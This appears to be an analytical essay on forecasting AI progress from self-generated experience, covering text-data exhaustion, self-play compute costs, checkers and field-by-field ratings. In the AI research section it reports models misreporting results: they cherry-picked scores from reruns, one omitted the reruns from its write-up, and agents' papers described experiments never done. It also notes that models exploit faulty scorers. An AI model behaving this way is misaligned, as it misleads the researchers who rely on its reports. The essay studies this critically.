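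AlphaTensor only partly fits this account. It copied no human algorithm, but it relied on synthetic demonstrations and on a game that people had designed. For 5 × 5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, it only matched the existing record, which later searches beat. A forecaster has to recheck each step of the account for every new subject area.

### When human text runs short

Human data is less of a limit if plenty of it is left. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated when language models would need more text than people have made public. Its 2024 revision puts the date between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

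Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation by Villalobos and colleagues, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives 510 trillion, with a plausible range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They think 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on, and that training on it several times can make it worth three to five times as much. If a fifth of the text is good enough and repetition makes it count four times, the usable stock is about 400 trillion tokens, which is also their estimate.

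The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they reach the whole stock after

$$t = \frac{\log(400/10)}{\log 2.4} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

or some time in 2028. The date comes a little earlier if developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

With growth this fast, the size of the stock hardly affects the date when it runs out. Doubling the stock would delay that date by less than ten months. Counting the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, raises the raw stock to 3,100 trillion tokens and delays the date by about two years. The estimate has also changed since the first version of the paper, which projected that high-quality text such as books and scientific papers would run out by 2026. By 2024 other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages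 could work better than such hand-picked collections.

The date matters much less if experience can take the place of text. As a rough model, suppose a system's effective training data is

$$D = T + kE$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens of human text, $E$ is the number of tokens the system generates itself, and $k$ is what a self-generated token is worth compared with a human one. Once $T$ is stuck at 400 trillion, one more year of 2.4-fold growth requires the equivalent of 560 trillion extra tokens. If $k$ is 1, the system has to generate 560 trillion tokens. If $k$ is 0.1, it has to generate ten times as many, and if $k$ is 0, no amount will do.

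The value of $k$ depends on what the system is supposed to learn. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. In formal proof, $k$ may even be above 1, because people have written few Lean proofs and a model's own checked proofs get harder as the model improves. Programming is similar where the tests are good. For essays and advice, J-Zero's results suggest that $k$ is above zero even when the only check is another model. But for facts that don't follow from what the model has already learned, such as last month's election results or how a new alloy behaves under stress, $k$ is practically zero unless the system can look them up or run an experiment. A shortage of text would therefore slow the growth of factual knowledge much more than progress in mathematics or code.

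A single number for $k$ is too simple because its value falls as a model exhausts what it can learn from its own output, which happened within a few rounds in R-Zero. So far, self-generated experience has mostly extended the supply of human text, and no useful language model has yet done without $T$. Even SPADE, whose proposer writes entire environments, did much better when it could start from human documents.

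Other kinds of data may also help. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects that enough data for the largest models of 2030 will be hard to find, but thinks a combination of synthetic data and data such as images and video should be enough. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion tokens. Unlike a model's own output, video contains new information about the world, so it could help in the areas where $k$ is low.

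### What the replacement costs

Replacing human data with self-generated data takes extra computation, and how much depends on the share of the system's attempts that are worth learning from. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked through an example in which a model writes 32 solutions to each problem and trains on five of them. Training on existing text takes one forward pass through the network, which makes a prediction, and one backward pass, which computes how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation. If a forward pass is one unit, the total is three units. With self-generated data, each useful solution takes $32/5 = 6.4$ forward passes to produce plus a backward pass, for a total of 8.4 units, or 2.8 times as much computation.

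If a share $f$ of the attempts is usable, the same reasoning gives a cost ratio of

$$\frac{2 + 1/f}{3}$$

Self-generated data costs 34 times as much as existing text when one attempt in 100 is usable, which developers can afford for valuable skills. If only one in 10,000 is usable, it costs more than 3,000 times as much, which they can hardly afford even for those skills. The formula also assumes that checking is free. If each check needs a laboratory or a panel of experts, checking will soon cost more than the chips.

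Spending more on compute doesn't guarantee a proportional gain, since reinforcement learning scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve and a pass-or-fail check yields at most one bit of information per rollout. To predict abilities from planned chip purchases, a forecaster needs a curve measured in the relevant field, and few such curves are public.

Forecasts based on computation can also be too pessimistic. Three years after AlphaTensor, a search using symmetric flip graphs beat its 5 × 5 record on a laptop. Nobody could have predicted this from the amount of computation used to train AlphaTensor, because trends in chip production don't predict new ideas.

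### Whether progress slows at the human level

Nothing in the rules of Go marks how well people play. In Hex, ratings rose steadily with computation until play was perfect. Steinhardt likewise sees no strong reason for AI abilities in general to level out at or below the human level. His reasoning is sound for a system that starts from random play and has an exact checker.

Progress can still slow near the human level for other reasons. Sometimes little or no improvement is possible, which may be true of multiplying 3 × 3 matrices. In other cases the system gets stuck before finding a better solution that exists, as AlphaTensor did with 5 × 5 matrices.

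With language models, a more likely cause is that people supply the problems and the answers. There are millions of school exercises but few research problems with known solutions, so practice material becomes scarce just as the model approaches the ability of the best people. Checking answers also gets harder. Yang and colleagues point out that people who evaluate answers to expert-level tasks may need a model's help to find mistakes.

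This suggests which systems will pass the human level easily. There is no reason for a theorem prover to slow down at that level if its proposer can write problems harder than any in the textbooks and Lean checks its proofs. A model that learns to write legal advice from lawyers' ratings may well slow down there, because lawyers can't reliably tell a very good answer from a slightly better one.

### How earlier forecasts have done

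Steinhardt's essay is useful for testing this reasoning because it gives dates and probabilities. He mentions AlphaZero as evidence that a general model trained on similar data could be superhuman at games, and "synthetic or self-generated data" as a way to keep training sets growing when text runs short, but he doesn't discuss self-play by name.

That second assumption affects one of his main estimates, how much work a company could get from copies of its own model in 2030. The estimate depends on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it, a ratio that grows with the size of the training set. He calculated that the ratio would grow only eightfold from its GPT-3 level if high-quality text were a hard limit, and about 180-fold if there were no limit. He chose 100-fold because he thought developers would almost certainly find some way to use lower-quality or synthetic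 data.

He forecast abilities by measuring how fast scores had been rising and extending the trend, with adjustments for possible slowdowns. He expected a 2030 model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. He proposed testing this by giving five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* to the model and to the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego. He gave the model a 50% chance of proving more of them than the median professor and doing it faster.

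AI has progressed faster in mathematics than forecasters expected. Steinhardt cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus whose median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came within a point of gold in 2024.

The rise since then has been steeper. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

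The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys lower scores, but correcting them can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to only about 9% on the others.

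Steinhardt's forecast date of 2030 now looks cautious, although the result doesn't settle the forecast, because finding an answer is not the same as writing a proof.

The whole gain cannot be credited to self-play, because laboratories seldom disclose how much self-play they use or in what form. Over those 14 months they may also have trained larger base models, bought more environments, collected more human-written problems and let their models run longer on each problem. Some of the gain may have come from reinforcement learning on human-written problems, which involves no proposer. To measure what a proposer adds, a laboratory would have to train the same base model with and without one, as Bailey and colleagues did with their small Lean prover.

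A forecaster can extrapolate a rising score without knowing what caused the rise, as Steinhardt did, but the cause matters for guessing when the trend will end. If the gain came from experts writing thousands of problems, it will slow when developers run out of experts or money, whereas a gain from a system that generates its own problems could continue for much longer.

Silver and Sutton forecast that experience will eventually provide far more data than people do, but this is harder to score because they gave no date. Developers have moved in that direction by spending a larger share of their computation on reinforcement learning. The essay's more distinctive claim, about agents with long experience of the real world, remains untested because the experiments published in 2025 and 2026 were still mostly in games, proofs, code and simulators.

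### AI research as a harder case

AI research is a useful contrast to competition mathematics. Much AI research happens on computers, and a program can often score the result of an experiment. Taken at face value, "checkable fields go first" might imply that AI research would be among the first fields AI masters.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper it has never seen. Owen and Bye chose the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU hours each and no internet access.

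On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, so the figure fell to 15% at equal running time. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also misreported their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up left out the reruns. Picking the best score inflates the result because scores vary by chance. If a useless method runs ten times and its scores are normally distributed around the baseline, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline.

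Knowing the method helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

The test sets a high standard, because people publish the methods that worked. Many human researchers with a new idea and 3,000 hours of processor time would also have ended up with nothing. The test also used only one paper, and a different paper might have given a different result. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

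*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the same conclusion. It reports that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. But when agents wrote papers on two open-ended questions, the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both papers.

In a Carnegie Mellon University test that covered other sciences, nine AI systems each attempted 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and materials science, according to the Russian edition of *Inc.* At most one of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions that specialists had set. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, most often because they described work the models hadn't done. The exact counts are doubtful because the judge was GPT-6 Astra, itself one of the nine, and its ratings of quality matched those of human scientists only about two-thirds of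 the time.

Agents are getting better at the smaller tasks in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These are a company's estimates of its own progress, but they fit fairly well with Steinhardt's forecast that in 2030 models would run experiments and write them up, while people chose the direction and judged the results.

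An automatic score therefore isn't enough for AI to become capable in a field early. In InnovationEval, each attempt at a new method took many hours of computation, while AlphaGo Zero could finish a game of Go in a minute or two. InnovationEval's models also weren't trained on the task, so they relied on skills they already had. Such training is conceivable but expensive. If one attempt costs $5,000 in processor time, 10,000 attempts cost $50 million, for a single kind of research problem. A large company could pay that if it expected the skill to carry over to other problems.

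### A procedure for rating a field

Steinhardt expected a 2030 model to have the most effect on tasks that use its strongest skills, that need only data it can collect quickly, and that either split into reliable steps or come with automatic feedback. His conditions describe how to use a finished model. To forecast whether a model can learn a field from its own experience, it helps to assess the checker, the cost and speed of a rollout, the model's initial success rate, and the supply of problems.

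Formal proof and drug development are near opposite ends of the range. For drugs, a rollout here means taking one candidate through human trials, and the figures are round numbers for illustration.

| What to rate | Formal proof | Drug development | How it moves the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Exact: Lean accepts only valid proofs | Noisy: patients differ, and rare side effects may appear only after approval | A poor checker lowers the level the system can reach and makes reported gains less credible |
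| Cost and speed of a rollout | Minutes on a computer | About seven years and a great deal of money | Slow rollouts move the date back, however many chips a company owns |
| Starting success rate | High on easy theorems, near zero on the hardest | About one in ten candidates that enter trials | A rate near zero means that learning can't start without easier problems |
| Supply of problems | Practically unlimited, if the proposer keeps them useful | Limited by known diseases, biological targets and volunteers | A small supply means an early plateau |

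It is easy to give one good rating too much weight. Suppose a system makes $N$ attempts at a time, each taking time $t$ and succeeding with probability $p$. It then gets

$$\frac{Np}{t}$$

successes per unit of time to learn from. With 1,000 attempts at a time, five minutes each and a success rate of 1%, a theorem prover gets two successes a minute, or 2,880 a day. A drug company that somehow tested 1,000 candidates at a time, with a success rate of 10% and seven years per trial, would get 100 successes in seven years, about one every 26 days. The drug company has ten times the success rate and learns more than 70,000 times as slowly.

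Drug trials produce detailed measurements as well as an overall result, so the comparison slightly understates the information they provide. But the gap is too large for any realistic amount of detail to close.

For formal proof, the ratings support a bold forecast that systems will keep improving, past the best human mathematicians, at proving theorems that someone has already stated. The weakest point is the supply of problems. An unguided proposer drifts toward cluttered problems, as it did in the Stanford experiments, so progress is likely to come in spurts as developers find and fix such failures. The starting success rate is a smaller worry, because a system can work up to a hard theorem through easier variants, as AlphaProof did.

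The forecast covers only what Lean can check, which doesn't include whether a theorem is worth proving or whether a new definition will be fruitful. Mathematics as a whole needs at least two forecasts, and the one for choosing good questions should look more like the forecast for essays.

The stages of drug development also need separate forecasts. A program can score the predicted fit between a molecule and a protein in seconds, a laboratory can test a molecule on cells within days or weeks, and only the last stage, testing in patients, takes years. Self-generated experience could soon make a system very good at the first stage. How much that helps depends on how well the score predicts what happens in patients, because a system that trains against a faulty scoring program learns to exploit its faults. Laboratory tests would catch some of these errors, so the forecast should be more optimistic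 for companies that can run many tests automatically.

Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test. If AI made design instantaneous, the total would fall only from ten years to seven. Choosing better candidates would help more. If one in five passed the trials instead of one in ten, half as many candidates would need testing for each approved drug. A forecaster should therefore expect fewer failures before much faster drugs, and should allow at least one full round of trials before any improvement shows up in the approval rate.

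Most work falls between these two. Ordinary programming has fast rollouts and a decent checker, but tests can miss faults that matter to users. Slide design also has fast rollouts, but its checker is weak, and people keep patching it by buying new environments and rubrics. The checker deserves the most attention in such fields because its rating is the most likely to change.

### What would change the forecast

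The ratings treat each field separately, so they leave out the possibility that skills learned in checkable fields will spread to the rest, which would make the order of fields matter much less. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described the opposite possibility to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that systems might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but continue to fall short in real use. He thinks this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some general improvement. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that progress could plausibly disappoint in this way, and added that poor judgement and an inability to check their own work might continue to hold models back.

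Several observations should raise expectations for self-generated experience:

- **A long run without new human problems.** J-Zero improved for at least ten rounds. A run of several hundred that kept improving on independent tests would suggest that developers had solved the worst causes of stalling.
- **New abilities under an exact checker.** The best evidence would be a model that regularly solves problems its base model never solves in, say, 100,000 attempts. To count for much, the developer would have to release both models.
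- **Transfer to work that people judge.** Training only on proofs and code might make a model clearly better at, for example, planning experiments, in the opinion of experts who don't know which model they are rating.
- **A better result on InnovationEval.** Owen and Bye plan to repeat and expand the test. A model that matched a recent discovery it had never seen, and reported its work honestly, would be a sign that expensive rollouts are less of an obstacle than they seem.
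- **Simulated designs that work in reality.** If molecules or robot skills from self-play succeeded in physical tests about as often as the simulator predicted, Sutton's objection to simulators would lose much of its force.

Others should lower them:

- **Scores that rise only where developers train.** Rapid gains on purchased environments and flat results on new kinds of task would favour the view that human-built environments set the pace.
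- **A widening gap between judges and reality.** Yang and colleagues recommend measuring three things separately: how capable the model is, how faithful its feedback is, and how good its practice material is. If the first seems to improve while the second gets worse, the improvement may not be real.
- **Ceilings that don't move.** In the Lean experiments, self-play raised the estimated ceiling by only 7%. If larger models and better proposers gain no more than that, self-play is a useful refinement of ordinary reinforcement learning and little else.
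- **Environments that wear out faster.** If each new model needs a fresh set of human-built tasks, and each set costs more than the last, then people are still the limit and the forecast should follow their numbers and wages.

Record benchmark scores are weaker evidence than any of these. A jump like the one on FrontierMath should raise forecasts of AI progress in mathematics, but it should affect forecasts about self-play much less until the developer explains how it trained the model.
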